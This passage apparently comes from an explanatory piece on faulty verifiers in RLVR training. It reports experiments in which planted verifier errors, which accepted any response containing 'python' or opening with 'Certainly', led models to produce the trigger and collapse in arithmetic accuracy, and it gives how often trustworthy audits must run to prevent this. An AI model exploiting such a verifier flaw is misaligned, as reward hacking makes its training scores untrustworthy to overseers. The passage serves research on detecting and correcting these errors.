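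Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Egashira and colleagues that show how much the choice of phrase matters. When the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the trigger "python", the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in clean training. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half of the time didn't cause this damage, because it didn't give the model enough of an advantage. The experiments were about faulty verifiers, but the researchers planted the errors deliberately, as an attacker would.

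The training record can't reveal errors of this kind. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. A program that reads only the record can't tell which accepted answers are wrong, as in the two-worlds example in the previous section. It also can't be guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without losing right ones.

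Moya and colleagues show that checking some accepted answers by a trustworthy method can help correct for a verifier's errors. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the verifier's rewards rose, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend. But the audits may have to be frequent. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step meant that progress was delayed instead of stalling permanently. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.
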